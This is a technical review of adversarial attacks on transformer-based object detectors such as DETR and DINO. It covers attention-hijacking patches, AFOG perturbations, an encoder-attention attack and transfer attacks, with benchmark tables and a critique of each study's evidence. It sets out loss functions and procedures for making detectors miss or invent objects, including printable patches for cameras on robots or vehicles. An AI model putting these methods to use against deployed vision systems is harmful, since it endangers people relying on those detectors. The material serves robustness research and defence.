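$$s_{mqk} = \frac{(U_m z_q)^\top (V_m x_k)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{mqk} = \frac{\exp(s_{mqk})}{\sum_j \exp(s_{mqj})}.$$

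The score $s_{mqk}$ is the attention logit, $U_m$ and $V_m$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors being compared. The second step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1.

The computation needed for self-attention grows quickly with image size, because it compares every token with every token, including itself. A feature map of 25 × 25 positions has 625 tokens and 390,625 pairs. Doubling the resolution in each direction gives 2,500 tokens and 6.25 million pairs.

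Deformable attention avoids this cost by letting each query read only a few positions:

$$\text{DeformAttn}(z_q, p_q, x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} W_m \Big[ \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{mqk}\, W'_m\, x(p_q + \Delta p_{mqk}) \Big].$$

In deformable attention, each query has a reference point $p_q$ on the feature map. For each attention head, the network predicts $K$ offsets $\Delta p_{mqk}$ from that point and samples the features at the resulting positions. Zhu and colleagues extend this to feature maps at four resolutions. With four points on each map, every head samples 16 positions per query, regardless of image size. Deformable DETR and DINO both use this design.

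The two forms also compute their weights differently. In dot-product attention, a key's weight depends on how well it matches the query, so an attacker can raise the weight by changing the key's content. Deformable attention computes both the offsets and the weights from the query's features alone, so changing a key's content within that layer affects neither whether it is sampled nor how much weight it receives.

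### A patch that captures the encoder's attention

Suppose the encoder compares a query with 625 keys, and all the logits are 0. Each key then has a weight of 0.0016. If one key's logit rises to 10, its weight rises to 0.97, and the other 624 keys split the remaining 0.03. If the same key's logit rises this way for every query, the encoder mostly passes on the content of that key's token.

Attention-Fool, which Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Give Me Your Attention*, uses a patch to produce this effect. They first asked why an ordinary gradient attack doesn't already produce it. A change to the image can affect an attention layer's output through the values or through the attention weights. The gradient for the weights has to pass through the softmax, where the derivative of a weight $A$ with respect to its own logit is $A(1-A)$, or about 0.001 when the weight is 0.999.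 In DETR's six encoder layers, the typical contribution through the weights was only 3% to 19% of the contribution through the values. PGD on the detection loss therefore mainly changes what the tokens contain and hardly changes which tokens the model attends to.

Attention-Fool defines its loss on the logits, before the softmax can shrink the gradient. For one head it is

$$L_{kq} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{j i^\star},$$

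where $i^\star$ is the token under the patch and $j$ runs over all $n$ queries. Raising this loss makes the chosen key more similar to the average query. For DETR, Lovisotto and colleagues applied the loss only to the first encoder layer and used the head with the highest value. They suspected that the transition from the convolutional backbone to the encoder was especially fragile, because the backbone produces large activations.

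In trained models, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, far away, so moving a single key into the query cluster can make it the best match for nearly all the queries at once. Training also produces large weights, which amplify small changes. In DETR's encoder, the largest amplification factor of the matrix that combines the query and key projections was about 1.3 before training and between 8 and 50 afterwards.

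The experiment used 100 COCO images, scaled so that the shorter side was 800 pixels. PGD optimised a patch near the top-left corner for 1,000 rounds to make the detector label objects as background. The patch could take any colours. To measure the effect on the rest of the scene, the evaluation excluded boxes more than half inside the patch. The table gives the mAP for patches of 64 × 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image.

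| DETR backbone | Clean | Detection loss only | Both losses | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0% | 34.9% | 21.0% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-50, finer feature map | 54.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-101, finer feature map | 56.7% | 34.7% | 4.2% | 10.2% |

Adding the attention loss made the attack stronger in all four cases. The attention loss alone, which does not use the detector's output, also did more damage than the detection loss alone, though less reliably with smaller patches. Across the three patch sizes and four models, it did more damage in nine of twelve cases, but at 48 × 48 pixels it was slightly or clearly less effective on both ResNet-50 models. The effect also varied widely between versions of the same detector. With both losses and the largest patch, DETR retained 21.0% with one backbone and 2.1% with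 another.

### Paired patches against deformable attention

Deformable attention removes the target that Attention-Fool relies on. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Each query reads only a few keys, and many queries don't read even the most popular key. The choice of keys also depends on each query's features, so an attacker has no fixed pattern to exploit. In the paper's tests, an attack drawn mainly from Attention-Fool had little effect on Deformable DETR, even with the largest patches (48 × 48 pixels in 768 × 768 images).

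Their own attacks change where the queries look. One loss pulls the sampling positions towards chosen target points $T_k$, and another raises the attention given to those positions:

$$L_{\text{in}} \propto \sum_{q,k} \lVert p_q + \Delta p_{qk} - T_k \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{att}} \propto -\sum_{q,k} A_{qk}.$$

Both sums also run over the encoder's layers, heads and feature maps. In the paired version, the attacker optimises a source patch to minimise $L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{att}}$, which directs the queries to a second patch, the target patch. The attacker optimises the target patch separately to raise the detection loss. According to the supplement to the WACV conference version, *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025), the source patch magnifies the target patch's influence by making many more queries attend to it.

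A simpler variant combines both functions in a single patch that attracts the queries to itself. Two other variants only move the sampling positions, either towards the target points or away from them, and need neither labels nor the detection loss. All four require the model's parameters.

On COCO images, the paired patches and the single combined patch both reduced Deformable DETR's average precision to 0%, even with patches smaller than 48 × 48 pixels, which is 0.4% of the image. The variants that only moved the sampling positions needed larger patches. Using more patches made the attacks more effective, as did spreading them evenly over the image, as we would expect if a patch mainly influences nearby tokens. Models with more attention layers were harder to attack.

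The same approach worked on MVDeTr, a detector that uses deformable attention to combine seven camera views of one area. Patches covering 0.1% of the total image area, or about three patches of 46 × 46 pixels across all seven views, reduced its detection accuracy to 0% on the Wildtrack pedestrian dataset. A patch in one view can affect the others because each query samples positions from every camera.

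These results show that deformable attention doesn't protect a detector from patches in general, but they give less evidence of how much the redirection contributes. Alam and colleagues trained their patches on 360 frames and evaluated them on only 40, and their comparison of patch sizes includes no patch trained on the detection loss alone. One combined patch also reached 0%, so Deformable DETR can fail without a pair of patches. They suggest printing the patches on a T-shirt and a bag, but they inserted them digitally in their experiments.

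### AFOG: detection loss with a weighting map

AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient) computes a faint perturbation over the whole frame instead of a patch. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues presented it at ICCV 2025 in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. The "attention" in its name is a map of weights, one per pixel, which the attack learns along with the perturbation, and not the detector's own attention, which AFOG does not target.

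The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean image $x$ and treat its output as the correct answer.
2. Start with a random perturbation $P$ within the budget and a weighting map $A$ whose entries are all 1.
3. Form the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_\varepsilon(x + A \odot P)$. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each pixel's perturbation by its own weight, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection from PGD.
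4. Run the detector on $x_{\text{adv}}$ and compute the loss.
5. Update $P$ with the sign of its gradient, as in PGD, and $A$ with its normalised gradient.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for ten rounds.

The loss has a box part and a class part:

$$L_{\text{AFOG}} = \sum_i \big[f(x, o_i) - f(x_{\text{adv}}, o_i^{\text{adv}})\big] + \sum_i \big[f(x, c_i) - f(x_{\text{adv}}, c_i^{\text{adv}})\big].$$

The first sum compares the detector's box outputs on the clean and attacked images, and the second compares its class outputs. Raising the loss lowers the detector's confidence in its original answers. Yahn and colleagues' update equations add the gradient, as their definition of the loss requires, but their pseudocode subtracts it.

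Two variants are designed to cause specific errors. AFOG-V is designed to make objects vanish, and it replaces the original answer with an empty list. AFOG-F is designed to make the detector report objects that aren't there. It starts from all the detector's predictions, including weak ones, and pushes them towards full confidence.

Yahn and colleagues tested the attacks on 5,000 COCO images with a budget of about 8/255. The table gives the mAP of the twelve detectors.

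| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| AlignDETR | 51.4% | 18.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
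| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| DETA | 62.9% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

No detector scored above 5.1% under AFOG-V. DETA and AlignDETR lost almost all their accuracy when the attacker changed the loss, although they seem fairly robust under AFOG alone. A high score under one attack may therefore reflect a poorly chosen loss rather than a robust detector. The backbone also gave no clear protection, since DINO collapsed with both the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin-L.

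AFOG's weighting map contributes less than the attack's name suggests. Removing the map weakened the attack by 15.1% on average and by 30.6% on InternImage, where the effect was largest. If these percentages are relative to the version without the map, InternImage's mAP would have been about 10.5% without the map, compared with 7.3% with it. Ordinary gradient steps on the detection loss would then account for most of the fall in mAP from 56.9%. The map also doesn't confine the perturbation to a few regions, since AFOG changed about 97% of the pixels.

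AFOG also works on convolutional detectors, because it needs only boxes and class scores. On VOC, it cut the mAP of YOLOv3 from 83.4% to 2.3%, although TOG cut it further, to 0.6%. Speed remains a problem for live video. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, AFOG took 1.45 seconds per image for DETR with ResNet-50, 7.13 seconds for DINO with Swin-L and 54 seconds for EVA.

### Resizing removes most of AFOG's effect

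Winter and colleagues tried AFOG for their February 2026 benchmark and found that resizing the attacked images greatly weakened the attack. They tested it against DETR on the VOC2007 test set, where DETR's clean mAP is 80.3% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. AFOG reduced this to 13.23% when DETR received the attacked images at the size AFOG had computed them. When they resized the images to the original photographs' dimensions before detection, the mAP was 66.56%. Resizing removed about 80% of the loss in mAP, even though the pixel changes reached 30 on the 0–255 scale, almost four times AFOG's usual budget.

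The probable cause is the loss of fine detail. DETR's standard image loader scales the shorter side to 800 pixels. A VOC photograph of 500 × 375 pixels therefore grows by a factor of about 2.1 in each direction, and the attack computes its perturbation for the enlarged version. Shrinking the image to its original size merges between four and five of these pixels into one, so neighbouring changes with opposite signs cancel, and enlarging the image again cannot restore them.

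On a robot, whether the attack works depends on where the attacker enters the image pipeline. An attacker who can alter the image after the software has resized it avoids the problem. One who alters the camera stream earlier needs a perturbation that survives resizing, which is possible in principle because the attacker can include the resizing step in the gradient calculation. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG as published and left it out of their main comparison. Their result shows that this attack is fragile, but not that resizing protects DETR from an attacker who expects it.

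### The encoder-attention attack

Yahn and colleagues noticed that DETR's encoder attention lost its structure during successful AFOG attacks. At first, a point on an elephant attended to the rest of the elephant, but by the eighth round it no longer did. In the failed attacks they examined, the structure remained. In August 2026, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues published *Corrupting Attention*, which presents an attack designed to break down this structure. The attack spreads a faint perturbation over the whole image, and its loss function does not use the detector's boxes or classes.

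The attacker first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps the detections with a confidence above 0.5. The tokens inside those boxes form a set $O$. For each token in $O$, the attacker records its row of attention logits in the final encoder layer, one logit per key, and computes a corrupted version $s^\star$ of that row. Ten rounds of PGD then look for a perturbation that brings the real logits close to the corrupted ones:

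$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \operatorname{mean}_{m,\; q \in O,\; k} \Big[ \big(s_{mqk}(x+\delta) - s^\star_{mqk}\big)^2 \Big].$$

Like Attention-Fool, the attack uses logits because the gradient through the softmax is tiny for weights near 1 or near 0, and most keys have weights near 0. When Jayasundara and colleagues defined the loss on the weights after the softmax instead, one version of the attack left DETR with 7.96% instead of 0.97%, and another left 7.45% instead of 1.28%.

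They tried four ways to corrupt a row. The table shows each one on a row with the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, which give the first key 83% of the attention. The last two columns give the mAP on COCO's validation images with a budget of 8/255.

| Target | Change to the row | Example | DETR, ResNet-50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | sets all logits to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97% | 4.73% |
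| Re-ranking | reverses the order | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 1.28% | 1.44% |
| Peak suppression | moves the peak to the least-attended key and flattens the rest | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2.48% | 1.59% |
| Permutation | shuffles the logits | 1, 4, 0, 2 | 2.58% | 9.22% |
| Random noise (control) | no target | – | 39.9% | 56.2% |
| No attack | – | – | 42.1% | 56.8% |

For DINO, the attack changes the weights that each query gives to its few sampling points. Unlike the patches of Alam and colleagues, it does not target the positions of those points.

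Dispersion was the most effective target on DETR, but on DINO with Swin-L it left mAP more than three times as high as re-ranking did. The 1.44% for Swin-L is therefore the best of four attempts. Jayasundara and colleagues used dispersion for all eight detectors they compared, including the billion-parameter EVA version of DINO, whose mAP fell from 62.1% to 11.56%. The perturbations still had some effect when transferred between DETR and DINO.

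The choice of layer made a difference. On DETR with ResNet-50, attacking one encoder layer at a time left the following mAP:

| Layer attacked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 3.60% | 4.61% | 7.36% | 3.36% | 2.57% | 0.97% | 1.03% |

Jayasundara and colleagues attribute the result for layer 6 to that layer's position directly before the decoder. Attacking all the layers together brought no further gain.

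### Is attention itself the weak point?

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude from the four targets that "the vulnerability lies in disrupting the attention". The evidence shows that attention logits are an effective target, but not yet that corrupted attention causes detection to fail.

The random-noise control rules out the possibility that any change of this size would break the detector, but it compares an optimised perturbation with an unoptimised one. A stronger control would use the same PGD procedure to disrupt another internal quantity, such as the backbone's features or the values in the same encoder layer. If that worked equally well, attention would have no special role in the attack's success.

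An attack on the encoder's attention logits may also change the tokens' values. The attacker can change only pixels, and the gradient reaches them from the encoder through the backbone. In the encoder, a token's features determine both its logits and its value. The corrupted target is a row with new logits and unchanged values, but no perturbation of the image can be expected to produce exactly that. The first encoder layer takes its image features straight from the backbone, so the perturbation can alter that layer's logits only by altering those features. The attack on this layer still left just 3.60%, slightly less than AFOG did.

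DINO raises the same difficulty. Its attention weights are a function of the query's features, so an attack that changes the weights must also change those features. The dispersion loss pulls every logit to zero, although any row of equal logits would give uniform attention. This stricter target may require a larger change to the features.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the detector on an attacked image while restoring the attention weights from the clean image. If detection recovered, attention would be the cause. They could also insert the attention weights from the attacked image into a clean run and see whether detection failed. Jayasundara and colleagues report neither test and leave the reasons for the vulnerability to future work.

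Comparisons with other attacks give mixed support. On DETR with ResNet-50, the encoder attack left 0.97% and AFOG left 4.1% with the same budget and number of rounds. The encoder attack stayed ahead even with a quarter of the budget or half the rounds, so attention logits are an efficient target on that detector. On DINO with ConvNeXt, AFOG did slightly better (3.9% against 3.98%), and on EVA the encoder attack led by less than one percentage point.

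The comparison also leaves out AFOG-V. On all six DINO versions that both groups tested, AFOG-V left a lower mAP than the encoder attack with dispersion. For example, it left 1.5% rather than 4.18% on ResNet-50, and 4.1% rather than 11.56% on EVA. On Swin-L, two of the other targets beat AFOG-V's 2.4%, with re-ranking leaving 1.44% and peak suppression 1.59%. If attention were the main weakness of these detectors, an attack aimed at it should outperform one that uses only the detection loss. It does on DETR, but mostly does not on DINO.

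The other baselines provide little evidence on this question. Jayasundara and colleagues copied them from Yahn and colleagues, who had taken them from earlier papers. Most are surrogate attacks, which had no access to the victim's gradients. The strongest of the older results for Swin-L, 42.3%, comes from GHFD, an attack computed on a Faster R-CNN. The 21.0% listed for Attention-Fool comes from the 100-image experiment with a visible patch, where the clean mAP was 53.0% rather than 42.1%.

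The new attack's practical value is also uncertain, because Jayasundara and colleagues report no resizing test. Their perturbation has the same budget as AFOG's and also comes from ten rounds of PGD on a single image, so it could be just as fragile.

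## How well does an attack made on one detector work on another?

Many white-box attacks transfer poorly to other detectors, sometimes even between two versions of the same model. Winter and colleagues generated TOG attacks on the YOLOv3 that Chow and colleagues had used, then tested the attacked VOC2007 images on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used detector library. The table gives the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

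| TOG variant | TOG's own YOLOv3 | MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72% | 75.84% |
| Untargeted | 1.88% | 59.47% |
| Vanishing | 17.22% | 66.87% |
| Fabrication | 37.09% | 68.15% |
| Mislabelling, most likely wrong class | 20.53% | 70.24% |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44% | 69.68% |

The two implementations share a design, but their parameters probably come from separate training runs, and they may prepare images differently. The benchmark doesn't show which difference matters more. Either way, knowing that a robot runs YOLOv3 would not be enough for an attacker using TOG.

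### Three attacks designed to transfer

CAA, EBAD and OSFD are designed to fool detectors whose gradients the attacker cannot compute. CAA and EBAD attack several surrogate detectors at once, on the reasoning that a perturbation which fools all of them is more likely to fool an unseen detector. OSFD attacks the internal features of a single surrogate.

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, introduced CAA. A detector takes in the whole scene, so they expected a false label to transfer better if the surrounding objects fit it. The attack works as follows:

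1. Collect statistics. For every pair of classes in a dataset, the attacker records how often they appear together, how far apart they are and how large they are.
2. Choose a goal, such as making the detector label a bird as a table.
3. Compute a perturbation on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, by minimising a weighted sum of their training losses for the desired output.
4. Show the image to the victim. If the attack fails, add a "helper object" that often accompanies the target class and compute a new perturbation. For the table, the attacker might relabel a second bird as a chair or insert a chair that isn't there.

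The attacker uses up to five helper models and six queries. The victim detector only has to return its ordinary list of objects, which the attacker uses to decide when to stop.

Cai and colleagues tested CAA on 500 VOC images with a stated perturbation limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. An attack succeeded if the victim detector output the target label in a box that overlapped the chosen object with an IoU above 0.3. The average success rate on six unseen detectors was 17.6% without helpers and 29.2% with them. Helpers with random labels and positions reached 26.7%, so the context statistics account for only about a fifth of the gain. Some of the rest may occur because each new helper gives the attacker another try.

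Of the six victim detectors, the two transformer-based ones had the lowest and joint-highest attack success rates. CAA succeeded on 20.2% of the images with DETR and 39.2% with Deformable DETR.

EBAD deals with a problem in combining surrogates. Detectors calculate their losses differently, and for this kind of attack YOLOv3's loss is nearly 60 times larger than that of Faster R-CNN. If the attacker simply adds the two, the gradient mostly serves the attack on YOLOv3. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, therefore give each of the $N$ surrogates a weight that is inversely proportional to its loss $L_i$:

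$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N L_i}.$$

With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total. EBAD then tunes the weights to the victim. It raises or lowers one weight, recomputes the perturbation with PGD, measures the victim's loss on the new image and keeps the weight that gives the lowest loss for the desired output. This requires more access than CAA does, since a deployed detector normally returns boxes, not a loss value.

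The next table shows how much each step adds. It gives the success rate on VOC images with $\varepsilon$ = 10, at most five queries and the same definition of success as for CAA.

| Weights | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | RetinaNet | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.9% | 91.5% | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| Balanced | 71.1% | 85.7% | 30.9% | 12.2% |
| Tuned to the victim, not balanced | 61.4% | 99.4% | 24.3% | 15.4% |
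| Balanced and tuned | 86.0% | 96.9% | 53.2% | 29.0% |

Using more surrogates also raised the success rate against DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 10.6% of images with one surrogate to 53.2% with five. All five surrogates were convolutional, so the attack did not need a transformer surrogate to work on DETR.

The Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD) attack, as Winter and colleagues describe it, combines a loss function with data augmentation, computing gradients on altered copies of the image. It suppresses the features that matter most to the surrogate and amplifies neighbouring ones, which leads to false detections. Raising the amplification parameter $k$ from 1 to 3 lowered the mAP of a YOLOv3 under white-box attack from 20.2% to 6.6%.

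### The 2026 benchmark

The original papers tested these attacks on different detectors and with different metrics. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues compared the attacks on seven detectors from MMDetection, all trained on COCO and tested on the VOC2007 test set. They left out TOG because it transfers poorly.

CAA and EBAD both used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. EBAD's victim-specific tuning also used one of these two, so the benchmark doesn't test EBAD at full strength on the other five detectors. In the table above, tuning to DETR raised the success rate with balanced weights from 12.2% to 29.0%. OSFD used a single surrogate, either YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN.

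The benchmark reports relative drops in mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For example, a drop of 93.4% for DETR means its mAP fell from 80.3% to about 5.3%. CAA and EBAD ran with $\varepsilon$ = 30, and OSFD with $\varepsilon$ = 5. An asterisk marks results on a detector that also served as a surrogate.

| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD, tuned to YOLOv3 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
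|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 75.8% | 92.1%* | 74.5%* | 91.3%* | 70.4% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 95.7%* | 72.5%* | 90.7% | 95.7%* | 89.8% |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4%* |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5% | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
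| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

OSFD transferred far better than TOG and Phantom Sponges. Its perturbations from YOLOv3 reduced DETR's mAP by 89.5%, whereas TOG's perturbations reduced the mAP of a second YOLOv3 by only about 22%. The choice of attack can therefore matter more than how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. The universal perturbation of Phantom Sponges reduced mAP by 2.3% on DINO and by 10.9% to 19.1% on the other detectors.

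The benchmark scores localisation and labelling separately, which shows whether an attack kept its intended effect when it transferred. The localisation score ignores class labels, and the labelling score is the share of real objects found with the right label. Each table cell gives the relative drop in localisation, then in labelling.

| Detector | CAA | EBAD, tuned to YOLOv3 | OSFD from YOLOv3 |
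|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 59.7% / 80.7% | 21.3% / 52.9% | 95.2% / 66.0% |
| DETR | 35.2% / 28.7% | 20.1% / 34.3% | 93.9% / 66.7% |
| YOLOX | 7.7% / 7.5% | 8.4% / 10.7% | 89.3% / 63.4% |
| DINO | 2.8% / 2.3% | 3.6% / 2.8% | 29.9% / 12.4% |

CAA is designed to change labels, and on Faster R-CNN, one of its surrogates, it harmed labelling more than localisation. On DETR, it harmed localisation more. So a transferred attack can cause harm without causing the error the attacker wanted. But EBAD still harmed DETR's labelling more than its localisation.

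The two scores don't completely separate the errors, because missed objects also lower the labelling score but false detections don't. Under OSFD, DETR lost 93.9% of its localisation score but still found and correctly labelled about 31% of the objects. False detections probably account for much of the difference.

### Do attacks fail to transfer to transformers?

In tests by Winter and colleagues, DINO with a Swin-L backbone was the only transformer-based detector that held up against OSFD attacks made on other detectors. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that modern attacks show "a significant lack of transferability to transformer-based architectures". OSFD cut the mAP of DETR, which has a transformer head, by about 90% from every surrogate. It cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone here, by 78–86% from convolutional surrogates. Even DINO lost 40.2%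 of its mAP when the surrogate was Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone. Its mAP was then about 54%, and it still found 79% of the objects with the right label. The paper's discussion leaves out this result and gives DINO's loss under OSFD as 27.3%.

The transformer head is unlikely to be what protected DINO. DETR and FCOS both have ResNet-50 backbones, but only DETR has a transformer head, and it lost more than FCOS under CAA and EBAD and about as much under OSFD.

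A transformer backbone may help, but the evidence is mixed. Mask R-CNN lost only 16–17% under CAA and EBAD, much less than FCOS, but YOLOX, which is fully convolutional, lost even less. Among these detectors, resistance to the two attacks follows clean accuracy more closely than type of backbone. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because OSFD cut the scores of YOLOX and Mask R-CNN by 70% or more, even though their clean mAP is within three points of DINO's.

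Size and pre-training are also plausible causes. Jayasundara and colleagues list 217 million parameters for DINO with Swin-L and 40 million for DETR with ResNet-50. Developers usually pre-train Swin-L on a much larger image collection than ResNet-50. Size, pre-training and backbone design all change together in the benchmark, so its results can't isolate the effect of size or pre-training.

DINO may have been robust partly because no surrogate closely resembled it. This fits the results better than the partial explanation Winter and colleagues give, that DINO itself never served as a surrogate. FCOS, DETR and YOLOX never did either, yet OSFD cut their mAP by 70–97%. Attacks from the Swin-T surrogate did 2.6 times as much damage to DINO as those from Faster R-CNN. Similarly, OSFD from Faster R-CNN did the most damage to FCOS and DETR, which share its ResNet-50 backbone, while OSFD from YOLOv3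 was stronger on Mask R-CNN and YOLOX. No surrogate had a Swin-L backbone or DINO's head, so DINO's robustness to attacks from a closer match is untested.

Older results show the same gap between DETR and DINO with Swin-L. In the figures that Jayasundara and colleagues compiled from earlier work, surrogate attacks with a budget of about 16/255 always reduced DETR's mAP by a larger percentage than DINO's. GHFD, for example, reduced DETR's COCO mAP by about 70% and DINO's by about 26%.

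DINO resists transferred attacks but not white-box attacks, where the attacker has its parameters. White-box attacks left the same combination of head and backbone with as little as 1.44%.

### Shared backbones

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (August 2026) tested backbones more systematically in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They studied eleven models trained on BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. Six were object detectors, and five performed instance segmentation, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. For each model, they ran 40 rounds of PGD on 1,000 images with $\varepsilon$ = 16/255, then tested the resulting images on all eleven. The table shows some of their results as mAP, for which they state no IoU threshold. Each column is a surrogate, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

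| Victim | Clean | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2% | 0.18% | 0.34% | 18.4% | 24.7% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 2.2% | 0.01% | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8% | 17.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 22.4% |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8% | 12.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% | 24.8% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 21.0% | 9.4% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 2.8% |

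Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the network. They tested Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, both with ResNet-50 backbones, and a perturbation computed on either one left the other with 2.2% or less. The attack on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 left a version with the same head but a Swin-T backbone with 17.0%. A change of depth mattered less, since the same attack left the version with the deeper ResNet-101 at 7.5%.

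Transfer doesn't depend only on the backbone, however. Faster R-CNN with Swin-T fell to 11.5% under the attack made on RetinaNet with ResNet-50, but only to 22.4% under the attack made on Mask2Former, which also has a Swin-T backbone. Attacks made on Mask2Former seem to transfer poorly in general, perhaps because it was the hardest of the eleven models to attack directly.

These results also suggest that attacks can transfer to transformers. The attack made on RetinaNet with ResNet-50 reduced the mAP of RetinaNet with PVT, a transformer backbone, by about 75%. Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker, as the attack made on Faster R-CNN with Swin-T reduced the mAP of the ResNet-50 detectors by about 40%, to 17–18%.

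Transfer also depended strongly on the perturbation budget. The table shows how much of the mAP of Mask R-CNN, one of the segmentation models, remained under perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN. Both models used a ResNet-50 backbone.

| ε (in units of 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of surrogate | 30.2% | 28.4% | 25.4% | 18.7% | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| mAP of victim | 19.8% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 1.5% |

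At 16/255, both models failed, but the attack caused many more false detections in Faster R-CNN than in Mask R-CNN, especially of riders and motorcycles. Chen and colleagues use such disagreements between models to detect attacks.

### Transfer within the DETR family

Attacks transfer well between DETR and a DINO model with the same ResNet-50 backbone. Jayasundara and colleagues tested AFOG and their own encoder-attention attack in both directions on COCO, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the victim's mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

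| Surrogate → victim | Clean | AFOG | Encoder-attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR → DINO | 49.2% | 17.81% | 12.19% |
| DINO → DETR | 42.1% | 13.20% | 12.35% |

The victim detectors lost between 64% and 75% of their mAP. DINO's design and training procedure therefore don't prevent transfer by themselves. The resistance in the 2026 benchmark more likely comes from the Swin-L backbone, its size or its pre-training, though the comparison isn't exact because the two studies used different attacks and datasets. DETR and this version of DINO also share a backbone and a general type of head, so the result doesn't show which of the two allowed the attack to transfer. Testing an attack made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 against the same DINO would help separate their effects.

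An attack's success in the white-box setting was a poor predictor of how well it transferred. When the attacks were made on DETR itself, the encoder-attention attack left it with about a quarter of the mAP that AFOG did, but when they were made on DINO, both left DETR with almost the same mAP.

According to Jayasundara and colleagues, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2026, *Applied Intelligence*) found that adversarial examples transfer readily among DETR variants but much less effectively to convolutional detectors such as Faster R-CNN. The OSFD attack transferred strongly in the other direction, from Faster R-CNN to DETR. A single transfer score for the two architectures would hide this difference, although the two findings come from different attacks.

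### The same ε can look very different

Comparing how well attacks transfer is fair only if their perturbations are about equally visible, and using the same $\varepsilon$ doesn't ensure this. CAA applies $\varepsilon$ only to each step, not to the total change, so its largest pixel change averaged 43.5 with $\varepsilon$ = 10 in measurements by Winter and colleagues.

Even a strict limit doesn't show how many pixels changed, or whether the changes form a visible pattern. Winter and colleagues therefore also used LPIPS, which runs the original and attacked images through an image classifier and measures the distance between the internal features it produces for each. Higher values mean a larger perceived difference. The table also includes the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

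| Attack | ε | Largest change | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
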